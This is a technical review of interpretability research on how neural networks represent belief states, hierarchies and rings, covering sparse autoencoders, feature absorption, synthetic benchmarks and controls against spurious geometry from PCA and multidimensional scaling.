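A network can predict perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves RRXOR perfectly but whose belief geometry is not linear. The theory determines which beliefs an ideal predictor must distinguish, but their linear representation is an empirical finding about trained networks. Shai and colleagues did not test whether trained networks use the geometry to update their beliefs.

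### A different fractal halfway through the network

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a transformer computes beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, each update needs the previous belief, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. It adds up one vector per token, using nonnegative weights, and in the first layer each vector carries information about a single token.

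Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what the best belief would be if every token had to make its contribution separately. Their constrained update is

r = π + Σ [Pr(state now | token s) − π], summed over the tokens s seen so far

where π is the belief before any token. For Mess3, the term for a token n steps back is a fixed arrow towards that token's corner, multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each other state. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and found this pattern in the weights. Attention depended almost entirely on distance and shrank by a factor of about 1 − 3x per step, and the vectors that it added pointed to the corners of a triangle.

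One of their versions has x = 0.15 and emits the matching token with probability α = 0.6. The two updates then nearly agree on short sequences and drift apart on long ones:

| Tokens seen | Belief in state 1, Bayes' rule | Belief in state 1, constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| A, then A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A long run of A | 0.818 | 0.926 |

Under Bayes' rule, each further A changes the observer's belief less because the observer is already confident. The constrained update does not capture this effect because it computes each token's contribution independently of the others. Its points form a fractal made of three exact copies of the whole at 55% of the size, whereas the true beliefs form a fractal whose copies are distorted. The MLP after the attention layer transforms the first fractal into the second.

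Piotrowski and colleagues observed both fractals in the trained networks using PCA instead of a fit to the true beliefs. They used the beliefs to colour the points and sometimes rotated the axes slightly to match the theory. This is closer to discovery than the regression was, but a network trained on a single process contains little else for PCA to find. Even so, in the version of Mess3 with x = 0.15 and α = 0.2, where tokens reveal little about the state, one component held 96% of the variance in the final activations. That component probably reflects something other than the beliefs, because Mess3 treats its three states alike and so its beliefs vary equally in both directions of the triangle.

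If a blind method returned the halfway fractal from the layer after attention, comparing it with the true beliefs would lower the method's score even though it had reported the network's geometry correctly. The constrained formula gives the right target for only some versions of the process. It matched closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and less well further from that range. The 2024 network of Shai and colleagues, with α = 0.85, is outside the range. At that setting the formula already gives state 1 a "probability" of 1.29 after two As, which places the point outside the triangle.

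The architecture can also prevent the planted shape from forming. If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence should change sign at every step. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because its weights cannot be negative. For x = 0.5, networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted worse. Networks with a second head, whose vectors point the opposite way, recovered the full shape.

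### Five processes in one network

A network that tracks only one process can't test whether a discovery method separates several. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) planted five processes at once in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Three were Mess3, and two were Bloch Walks, which have four tokens each and a hidden state that behaves like a quantum bit. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate a Bloch Walk, but the same update formula applies, and the points lie in a disc instead of a triangle. At each step, each process emits one symbol, and the experimenters replace the combination of five symbols with one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 numbers. Nothing in these numbers indicates that there are five processes.

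In theory, the network could represent the five processes with either of two geometries. Each process needs three numbers to describe its state, so a joint representation that covers every combination has 3⁵ = 243 entries and varies in 242 dimensions. A factored representation keeps a separate belief about each process, each in its own plane, and needs only 10 dimensions. If the processes are independent, the factored representation loses no information, because an observer who starts with independent beliefs about them will still have independent beliefs after every token.

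Regression cannot distinguish a factored representation from a joint one, since the belief about one process is also a linear function of the joint representation. Shai and colleagues counted dimensions with PCA, which needs no labels. After training, 11 components explained 95% of the variance in the activations. The predicted number was 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. A network with 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint representation, also tended toward the factored form.

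To see how the five beliefs were arranged, the researchers varied the symbols of one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, and ran PCA on each resulting set of activations. The dimensions needed for the five sets added up to 14, but the pooled activations needed only 12. The two totals would be equal if the subspaces were perpendicular, so the subspaces were close to perpendicular but overlapped slightly. This procedure requires control over each process, which nobody has for ordinary text. Shai and colleagues call for new tools that could find such subspaces without supervision.

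They also tested whether networks still factor when this reduces accuracy, by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. An observer then cannot tell whether a token is genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five processes, so the best predictions require the joint representation. At every noise level they tried, the network still compressed its activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed near 10 dimensions when noise was low, but slowly spread into more when it was higher. The geometry a discovery method should find can therefore depend on when training stopped.

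The result was less clear for recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions matched the transformer, but one with 64 needed about 16 components to explain 95% of the variance. A linear map could still recover the five beliefs from the activations of every recurrent network.

### A search for the five processes

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a blind method on a network of this kind, a transformer with three layers and 128 dimensions. The design was nearly the same, with three Mess3 processes, two Bloch Walks and 432 tokens, but the five processes all had different settings. The network predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

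The method combines tools introduced in earlier sections:

1. Train TopK SAEs with 256 atoms on the activations of each layer.
2. Sort the atoms' directions into groups by k-subspace clustering.
3. For each group, set all other atoms to zero and decode, which gives the group's contribution to each activation.
4. Fit simplices with two, three, four and five corners to these contributions, and keep the number of corners after which the error stops falling sharply.

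Clustering the atoms makes more sense here than clustering the activations, because every activation is a sum over all five processes, while a single atom may lie in the plane of one. Atoms on opposite sides of a belief triangle share a plane even though their directions are not similar, as on a tiled ring. But any two directions share some plane, so there is evidence for a cluster only when a process has three or more atoms. The clustering therefore works best when the SAE has tiled each shape.

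The last step is a form of archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994. It finds a few extreme points and approximates every data point as a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. If the data are beliefs in a triangle, the extreme points should be the corners and the weights should be the probabilities of the hidden states. Levinson used AANet, a neural network version that can also fit curved data.

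Archetypal analysis places the corners at the most extreme data points, where the belief in one hidden state may still be below 1. In the Mess3 version with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, even an endless run of one token raises that belief to only 0.818. A perfect fit would put a corner there and give a belief of 0.818 a weight of 1. The gap is smaller when tokens reveal more about the hidden state, as with the 2024 settings of x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, where the belief can reach 0.989.

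Levinson reports that the method recovered all five processes. In the best setting, the clustering produced six groups, five that each matched a different process and one that was noise. Linear regressions from the five matched groups to the true beliefs had a held-out R² of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the three Mess3 processes, and 0.58 and 0.55 for the two Bloch Walks, with a mean of 0.61. For the Mess3 groups, the simplex fit consistently gave three corners, the correct number.

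### How blind the search was

The SAEs, the clustering and the simplex fits used no labels. Matching the groups to the processes did, which is legitimate because it is part of scoring. The choice of setting is more of a problem. Levinson tried 13 values of TopK on each of three layers, which makes 39 SAEs before any change in the number of groups, and the table of scores comes from one combination of 12 active atoms, six groups and layer 1 activations. The paper calls this the best setting but gives no rule for choosing it without the true beliefs. An appendix refers to the "best-recovering" SAE for Mess3, which had only three active atoms, and recovery can be measured only by using the true beliefs.

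If Levinson chose the setting by its score, then the search used the labels, so 0.61 is the best score available and a researcher without labels should expect a lower one. Scoring on held-out data does not correct for this, because it only protects against overfitting in the regression. The one-to-one match is also weaker evidence than it appears. If each of five groups matched a process at random, all five would match different processes about 4% of the time, so 39 attempts would produce one or two such matches by chance. An R² of 0.89 is much harder to explain by luck than one of 0.31. A stricter test would choose the setting on one trained network and report the scores from another.

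Six is also a convenient number of groups for five processes, and someone who did not know there were five might have chosen 3 or 50. Levinson faced this problem in a later stage, with Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, and added a prediction test to filter the candidates.

The scores measure how well a group predicts the beliefs, so they do not directly test whether the corners of the fitted simplex coincide with the hidden states. Levinson also claims in the main text that the method identified the correct simplex dimension for every process, but the appendix supports this only for the three Mess3 groups. The Bloch Walks have no correct number of corners because their points lie in a disc.

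The reason some scores were low is less clear. A regression from the whole activation would give an upper limit on the score for each process. Without one, a score of 0.31 could mean that the method lost most of the geometry or that the network never represented it well. The network's accuracy suggests that the method lost it. If the settings have the same meaning as in the papers by Shai and colleagues, even an observer who knew every hidden state would guess only about 10% of tokens correctly. The network guessed 7.1% correctly, so it had probably learned most of what the tokens reveal.

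### Do the processes share directions?

Levinson attributes part of the difficulty to entanglement, meaning that the network represents several processes along the same directions. The evidence is that every PCA plot of layer 1 chosen to show one process also revealed at least one other. The third and fourth components, for example, separated the tokens of both Bloch Walks and of one Mess3 process.

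The same network could show both this and the nearly perpendicular planes that Shai and colleagues found in 2026, although the two observations seem to conflict. If two independent processes lie in perpendicular planes and vary equally, PCA can mix them, as it can mix equal circles in modular addition, and may return an axis halfway between the planes. A point's coordinate on that axis is (u + v)/√2, where u and v are one coordinate from each plane, so the axis reflects both processes even though the planes have no direction in common.

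The two networks also differ in depth, training and process settings. Shai and colleagues measured the planes at the last layer. Varying one process at a time in Levinson's network would show whether its subspaces overlap.

The atoms themselves appear to mix processes. Levinson plotted where two atoms from the best-scoring group fired in all five belief geometries. One fired near the top corner of each Mess3 triangle and at the centre of the Bloch Walk discs. The other fired near the bases of the triangles and around the rims of the discs. Because the processes are independent, an atom that responded to only one of them would fire evenly across the beliefs about the other four.

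This mixing is unsurprising in an SAE, because all five processes are present in every activation, as the circles are in modular addition, so sparsity cannot separate them. Shai and colleagues also note that belief geometries are dense within their subspaces, which does not fit the SAE assumption that concepts would be perpendicular if there were enough room. A method that looks directly for perpendicular subspaces, such as Huang and Hahn's neighbour distance minimisation, may suit these networks better. However, they designed it for groups of mutually exclusive features, so continuous beliefs that are always present would be a new test for it.

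## Networks trained on cyclic and hierarchical data

Circles are useful in networks trained on modular addition because rotation provides a way to add. But a network that only has to learn which properties belong to which items can also form a ring or a tree, because items with similar properties tend to get similar activations. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out when this happens in deep linear networks, which are simple enough that the geometry of the hidden layer can be calculated at every moment of training.

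### From shared properties to geometry

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that by a second matrix to get its output, with no ReLU or other nonlinearity. Saxe and colleagues trained one with 16 hidden units on four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. The input identified the item, and the target output indicated which of seven properties the item had. All four items shared one property, the animals shared another (they can move), the plants shared a third (they have roots), and each item had one of its own, such as flying for the canary.

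The associations between items and properties form a table, and a singular value decomposition splits this table into modes:

table = Σ sα uα vαᵀ, summed over the modes α

The vector vα gives each item a number, uα gives each property a number, and sα is the strength of the mode. One mode here has positive numbers for the two animals and negative ones for the two plants. If the network's weights start out small, it learns each mode almost independently of the others, at the rate

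da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where a is the strength of the mode in the network so far and τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow while a is near zero, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first. Broad distinctions are usually stronger because they account for more of the table. In the four-item dataset, the network needs about 60% as long to separate animals from plants as to separate the canary from the salmon.

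The delay comes from depth. In a network with a single weight matrix, the rate is (s − a)/τ, without the extra factor of a, so all the modes approach their final strengths together.

Between the two stages, the deep network has learned that some animals fly but not which ones, so it wrongly assigns both the salmon and the canary half the canary's correct value for "can fly". It corrects this once it learns the mode that separates the two animals. Until then, a clustering method should put them in one group.

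### Four leaves of a tree

Suppose that A and B are siblings in a binary tree, C and D are siblings on the other branch, and each item has many properties. To generate such data, Saxe and colleagues start each property at +1 or −1 at the root and let it flip with a small probability along each branch, so items with a more recent common ancestor agree more often. Let the covariance of an item with itself be 1, with its sibling 0.6 and with a cousin 0.2. The modes are then the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix:

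| Pattern over A, B, C, D | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing: it is the same for every item | 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | The two branches | 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | A from B | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | C from D | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

Apart from the uniform mode, there is one mode for each split in the tree. The strength s is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the finer splits take about √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long to learn as the first.

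The hidden activation of item i has the coordinate √aα · vα(i) on mode α, up to a rotation of the whole space. The items start close together, then separate into two clusters, and later each cluster separates into two items. Saxe and colleagues calculated this sequence and displayed it with multidimensional scaling. Their map resembles one that Rogers and McClelland had made from a nonlinear network trained on plants and animals.

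The tree is clearest partway through training, when siblings still almost coincide. By the end, cousins are only 1.17 times as far apart as siblings in the hidden layer, compared with 1.41 times in the properties. The ratio is smaller in the hidden layer because the network splits the strength of each mode between its two weight matrices.

The tree needs three dimensions after the uniform mode is removed, so a two-dimensional map can also misrepresent it. In PCA or classical scaling, the first axis separates the two branches. The two finer splits have equal eigenvalues, so the second axis can be either split or any mixture of them. If it separates A from B, then C and D have the same coordinates. If it mixes the two splits equally, the four items form a rectangle, as they would if they differed in two unrelated properties such as size and colour.

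A plot of the second and third components is even more misleading. The four leaves are evenly spaced on a circle, with siblings opposite each other. A search for pairs of equally strong components would therefore detect a ring, although the data contain only a tree.

Saxe and colleagues changed such a map by giving the canary and the rose one extra property in common, perhaps a bright colour. The distinction between animals and plants survived, but one of the two finer modes now separated the bright items from the dull ones, and the other separated the canary and oak from the salmon and rose. The salmon's category changed although its properties had not. This small change to the data was enough to rotate the two finer modes because they had been tied.

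### Six items on a ring

Now suppose that six items form a ring, with a covariance of 0.6 between neighbours, 0.3 between items two steps apart and 0.1 between opposite items. Every item has the same relation to the rest of the ring, so the modes are waves. The wave that goes through k cycles around the ring has the eigenvalue

λk = 1 + 2(0.6) cos(60°k) + 2(0.3) cos(120°k) + 0.1 cos(180°k)

| Cycles around the ring, k | Number of modes | Eigenvalue |
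|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 |

After the constant mode, the strongest modes are a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues of 1.2. They place item j at the angle 60°j, so the items form a circle in the right order. The network learns both at the same time, and takes about twice as long to learn the three-cycle mode and 2.4 times as long to learn the two-cycle pair.

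The circle is therefore nearly flat at first and later develops ripples in three more dimensions. Without the constant mode, the flat circle accounts for 77% of the variation in the properties but only 60% in the fully trained hidden layer. A block-sparse featurizer with two directions per block would fit the early circle well but miss 40% of the variation in the final one.

Here the circle comes only from similarities between items, and the network never has to add or rotate anything. Similar statistics in text may explain why language models arrange calendar terms in rings. An open chain of items also has wave-like modes, so it can look curved without being cyclic.

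Saxe and colleagues trained a network on the canary dataset, but they used the theory to calculate their maps for trees, rings, grids and other structures. Those maps show what a method should find in an ideal linear network.

### When the planted structure does not reach the network

A linear network can learn its data perfectly without containing the predicted shape. In the general solution, an invertible matrix Q multiplies the hidden activations, and the second weight matrix includes the inverse of Q, so the output stays the same. If the weights start small, Q is close to a rotation and nearly preserves distances. If they start large, Q can stretch the hidden activations. One choice of Q makes all four leaves of the tree equally far apart, which removes the tree from the hidden layer even though the network still predicts every property correctly. When Saxe and colleagues trained pairs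 of networks from large random weights, the two networks in each pair gave the same outputs but had different similarities between items in their hidden layers.

The structure can also be too weak to learn. Saxe and colleagues planted categories in a noisy table of No items and Nf properties. In each category, Ko items had Kf properties with probability p, while the background probability was q. They found that the network picks up a category only if

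C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) · KoKf/√(NoNf)

is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, they say that a network can easily learn a category of 40 items and 40 properties. This is optimistic. C is then only 1.26, and by their formula the cosine between the learned pattern of properties and the planted one is 0.43, so the network barely represents the category.

### A hierarchy inside each input

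Each leaf in Saxe's trees is a whole item, whereas the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) has a tree within each input, much as a sentence consists of phrases and a phrase of words. The model replaces a class label with one of m possible tuples of s symbols, then replaces each of these symbols with one of m tuples, and so on for L levels. The symbols at the bottom level are the input, from which the network has to recover the label. Two tuples that come from the same higher-level symbol are synonyms, so swapping them never changes the label.

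Cagnetta and colleagues trained fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to successive patches of the input. In one experiment, the data had three levels, eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight synonymous pairs for each symbol, which allows 16.8 million different inputs. According to their formula, a deep network needs about n_c·mᴸ training examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonymous pairs per symbol and L is the number of levels. For this experiment, that is 4,096 examples. A network with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

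To see what each layer had grouped together, they replaced tuples with random synonyms and measured

S = average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

where f is the layer's activation, x′ is the input x with synonyms swapped, and y is an unrelated input. If S is close to 1, the layer treats synonyms as differently as it treats unrelated inputs. If S is near 0, it has merged them. In the trained convolutional networks, S for the lowest level of synonyms was near zero from the second layer onwards, S for the next level from the third layer, and so on.

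A method should therefore find different groups at different depths. In the experiment above, the 64 possible pairs of input symbols should form eight groups in the second layer. Deeper layers no longer distinguish the synonyms within those groups, so searching them cannot recover the whole tree. The single hidden layer in Saxe's network, by contrast, keeps every level of the tree.

Unlike measuring S, clustering doesn't require a list of synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that, in a simplified network after one step of training, clustering the hidden activations can identify synonyms with √n_c times fewer examples than are needed for the network to merge them. Clustering can therefore reveal groups of synonyms whose members the network still treats as different.

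The network can find synonyms because they have the same frequency as each other within each class, while the frequencies of other tuples usually differ. When the rules were chosen to remove these correlations between tuples and classes, the data was still hierarchical, but deep networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs.

### Composed features

Dictionary methods can have trouble with such data even when the network's representation is simple. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a test with two pairs of features, which can be pictured as two colours (red and green) and two shapes (circle and square). Every input had one feature from each pair. The researchers trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to store the four features in two dimensions. It placed the two colours at opposite ends of one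 axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained SAEs on the compressed activations. The SAEs' atoms usually pointed along the diagonals, so they represented combinations such as "red circle".

Four atoms at right angles can rebuild every point in a plane exactly, whichever way they are rotated, as the compass code for a ring did. Only the sparsity penalty then distinguishes the true features from the combinations. If the strength of each feature varies evenly between 0 and 1, the average sum of atom strengths is:

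| Inputs | Atoms on true features | Atoms on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, always equally strong | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two features, strengths independent | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| As above, but 75% of inputs have only one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The penalty favours combinations in the first two cases, so the SAEs were doing what their training objective rewards. But the penalty does not explain all the results. Combinations appeared more consistently with independent strengths than with equal ones, although they reduce the penalty much less when strengths are independent. When 75% of inputs had only one feature, the true features had the lower penalty, and the SAEs found them more often but still not reliably. Some of those failures probably happened because training got stuck.

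The researchers also tried penalising atoms for pointing in similar directions. This did not help, because the combinations are as far apart as the true features. The researchers expect larger sets of colours and shapes to be easier, because ten of each would give 100 combinations but only 20 features, and each combination would be rare.

### Feature absorption

In a hierarchy, the incentive to combine features remains even when the combination is rare. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A is for Absorption* by training only an SAE, on generated vectors. They placed four features along perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and gave the SAE four atoms. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then allowed one feature, the child, to occur only when another, the parent, was present. The parent was present in 25%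 of inputs and the child in 5%.

The child's atom now pointed along the sum of the parent's and the child's directions. The parent's atom still pointed the right way but stopped firing whenever the child was present. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Both solutions rebuild the vectors exactly, but they differ in the strengths they need:

| Input | Share of inputs | Sum of strengths, true features | Sum of strengths, absorption |
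|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |

The child feature never occurs without its parent, so absorption doesn't increase the loss on any input. But combining two independent features can increase the loss when only one is present.

The parent's atom now has perfect precision, but it misses a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent, which gives it an F1 of 0.89. Absorption can also mislead a researcher who groups atoms by how they fire. In the data, the child always occurs with the parent, but the two atoms never fire together. An Ising model of the kind Bhalla and colleagues fitted would give this pair a negative coupling, as if the features excluded each other. The atoms' directions preserve the relation better, with a cosine of 0.71.

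In Saxe's network, each item always has the same activation, so the sparsest dictionary has one atom per item and no separate atom for animals or plants. A researcher would have to recover the tree from the angles between atoms.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One atom fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own atom. The "short" atom had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main atom's, but fired about five times as strongly. Removing the "short" atom from the activation strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant if the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the atom.

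### Nested dictionaries and matching pursuit

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to keep broad features intact (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Each Matryoshka SAE contains a series of dictionaries. The first has a few atoms, and each later one contains all the atoms of those before it. Every dictionary has to rebuild the input on its own, and training minimises the sum of their losses.

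In the parent and child example, suppose the first dictionary has one atom and the second has two. Under absorption, the parent's atom does not fire when the child is present, so the first dictionary leaves the whole vector unexplained, with a squared error of 2. If the atom fires whenever the parent is present, the error on those inputs is 1. This setup therefore penalizes absorption, while an ordinary SAE does not.

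The small first dictionary also causes the tilt that *Sparse but Wrong* describes, here towards the child, because a single atom has to represent both features. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best tilt in this example is 7 degrees, which is much less than the 45-degree mixture that absorption produces but still not an exact match to the planted direction. Nesting also does not protect a parent and child that enter at the same stage, since every dictionary then has both atoms or neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs will find the same features.

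The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) replaces the encoder with a search that adds one atom at a time, like the one in the recovery theorem of Bhalla and colleagues. Once the search has subtracted a parent's contribution, the child should be easier to detect in what remains.

The search changes how the SAE selects atoms, but this alone does not make the SAE learn the true features. If the search can select only one atom for the parent and child, a dictionary with absorption has zero error and the true dictionary does not. If it can select two, both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so their loss is the same. Whether the SAE learns the true features then depends on the rest of the data and on the course of training.

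### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared these designs on a much larger planted hierarchy. It generated vectors directly, without training a network. Each vector is a sum of about 34 directions out of 16,384, in a space of 768 dimensions. Of the 16,384, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with three levels below the root and four children for each node above the bottom level. The rest belong to no tree. A child can be present only with its parent, and two siblings can't be present together. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set, and some features are much more common than others.

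A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic, but it especially favors absorption, because the mixture of parent and child points in nearly the same direction every time.

They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 atoms and 200 million training vectors, and varied the average number of active atoms from 15 to 45. To score activity, they matched each atom to the closest planted direction and measured how well the atom's firing predicted whether that feature was present.

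- Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88 at best, and their atoms were closest to the planted directions, although they rebuilt the vectors poorly.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs rebuilt the vectors best but scored poorly on both measures of recovery.
- Probes trained with labels reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

The probes show that a linear readout could recover the information from the vectors. But part of the gap may come from the scoring. The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each probe but counted an SAE atom as active at any strength above zero, so faint interference could produce false alarms. The matching rule may also count absorption twice. If an atom has fully absorbed its parent, its direction is about equally close to the parent and the child. Parents are slightly stronger on average in this benchmark, so the rule may match a perfect detector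 of the child to the parent and score it as a poor detector.

The F1 of 0.88 is also an average over atoms, so planted features that no atom matches do not lower it. With 4,096 atoms, at least three quarters of the planted features go unmatched. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a small dictionary because they expect SAEs for language models always to have fewer atoms than the model has features. They blame the architecture and training of SAEs, since the planted features are directions by construction. But training a dictionary this small rewards merging features even without a hierarchy. They tested deeper trees but did not report a version without trees, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hierarchy.

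The choice of dictionary sizes may have helped the Matryoshka SAEs. Their nested dictionaries had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 atoms, and the first three sizes exactly match the number of features at each of the top three levels of the planted trees. Nobody could match the sizes this way for a language model. Matryoshka SAEs also did best when each node had two children and the trees were six steps deep, but there were still 128 trees, so the smallest dictionary still had one atom for each.

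The poor recovery by matching pursuit does not contradict the recovery theorem, because these SAEs have to learn their dictionary and the planted directions overlap too much for the theorem to apply. With 34 active features, the theorem requires the cosine between any two directions to be below 1/67, or 0.015, but a typical direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the overlap by using between 256 and 1,536 dimensions. Fewer dimensions meant more overlap, and as overlap increased, matching-pursuit SAEs rebuilt the vectors more accurately but recovered the planted features less well. The other SAEs rebuilt the vectors less accurately. The researchers conclude that the matching-pursuit search uses accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

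## Controls against geometry that is not there

The tests so far check whether a method finds a planted shape. A method that reported a ring for every input would pass whenever the planted shape was a ring, so experimenters also have to run the method on data without the shape. Pure noise is often too easy a test, because most false shapes come from ordinary properties of data, such as smoothness, that noise lacks.

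### How a straight line becomes an arch

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls. Multidimensional scaling drew two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain them, they considered n legislators spaced evenly along a line from left to right. With exact distances, the method would return the line. They assumed instead that only short distances are reliable, and used

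P(i, j) = 1 − exp(−|i − j|/n)

which nearly equals the true distance for neighbours but grows more slowly for legislators far apart. If x = i/n is a legislator's position, the two strongest components are approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. The sine rises along nearly the whole line, while the cosine is high in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting one against the other gives an arch.

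Three points are enough to show why the line bends. Suppose A and B are at squared distance 1, and so are B and C. On a straight line, A and C would be at squared distance 4. If their squared distance is only 2, the angle at B is a right angle by Pythagoras' theorem. A line has to bend whenever squared distance grows more slowly than the square of the separation. Diaconis and colleagues treat P as a squared distance in their calculation, and they note that much of it still holds without the exponential.

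### A chain and a ring of six points

Suppose that six points, A to F, form a chain. Each has a similarity of 1 with itself, and similarity falls by 0.2 with every step, so A and F have a similarity of 0. If similarity is the dot product, squared distance grows by 0.4 per step. For comparison, let six other points form a ring on which similarity also falls by 0.2 per step, counted the shorter way round. After removing the mean, PCA gives these eigenvalues:

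| Component | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0 |

The first two components place the chain at (0.68, 0.32), (0.50, 0), (0.18, −0.32), (−0.18, −0.32), (−0.50, 0) and (−0.68, 0.32). These points form a U, which someone expecting a cycle could mistake for a ring with a gap.

The eigenvalues give a first clue, since the ring has an equal pair while the chain's first eigenvalue is 3.7 times its second. Symmetry generally produces such pairs of waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the components to Fourier waves for any classical system on a lattice whose statistics are the same at every site. But eigenvalues alone can mislead, because a ring with unevenly spaced points can have an unequal pair, and the four-leaf tree in the previous section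 had an equal pair without any ring.

The full-space distance between the two ends is a better test. A and F are the most distant pair on the chain, at 1.41, whereas on the ring they are neighbours at 0.63. Persistent homology on the full vectors also distinguishes the two, with a loop in the ring from r = 0.63 to 0.89 and none in the chain at any r. Multidimensional scaling straightens the chain if it uses distances along links between neighbours.

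Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and reported that the years of the 20th century formed a circle in order, as weekdays and months did. But the years are not a cycle, because 1900 does not follow 1999. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the same finding as a U-shape, which an open chain would produce.

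### Waves from smooth noise

The chain's similarities can also come from pure noise. A researcher can generate such noise by replacing each number in a long list of independent random numbers with the sum of itself and the next four, then rescaling the sums to variance 1. Two sums m steps apart share 5 − m of the original numbers, so their correlation is 1 − 0.2m. If the researcher records many channels of this noise at six successive moments, the moments have the same similarities as the points A to F. PCA then returns the same waves, although no channel oscillates.

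Shinn (2023) showed that PCA can show geometry that is not there when applied to the smooth signals common in neuroscience. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that PCA on smooth data picks out slow waves much as a low-pass filter does, so very different datasets can give similar components.

Small errors in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), at slightly different times. Neuron i has strength aᵢ and time shift τᵢ, so its response is

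aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The population carries one signal, z, but its timing is mismatched across the population, so PCA finds a second component that resembles the signal's rate of change, z′. As the signal rises and falls, a plot of z against z′ traces a loop that starts and ends at zero and is due entirely to the mismatched timing.

Transformers can produce the same artefact across layers because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. If the updates were independent random steps, squared distance would grow in proportion to the number of layers, as it does along the chain. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the first component holds about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, and plotting one against the other gives a smooth arch. *The purposeful drunkard* stresses that random-walk behaviour from layer to layer means the researcher has found no pattern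 in how the network processes its data.

A better control for these artefacts than shuffling the time points is to run the whole analysis on noise with the same correlation over time as the data, or on random walks with the same step sizes. Shuffling is a poor control because it removes the smoothness along with any oscillation, so every smooth signal will look special by comparison. Good controls are especially important for methods that look for a particular pattern. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a relative of PCA designed to find rotating activity, finds rotations even in data that have none.

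### One factor or two?

A flat cloud of points may also combine two simpler features. Engels and colleagues' two indices, introduced in the section on synthetic vectors, test for this. The separability index S is near zero if the cloud splits into two independent features. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band, and is high if the cloud combines features that rarely occur together.

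To estimate S, Engels and colleagues rotated the cloud to 1,000 angles, counted points in a grid of 40 by 40 cells, and took the smallest value of the mutual information between the two coordinates, a and b:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

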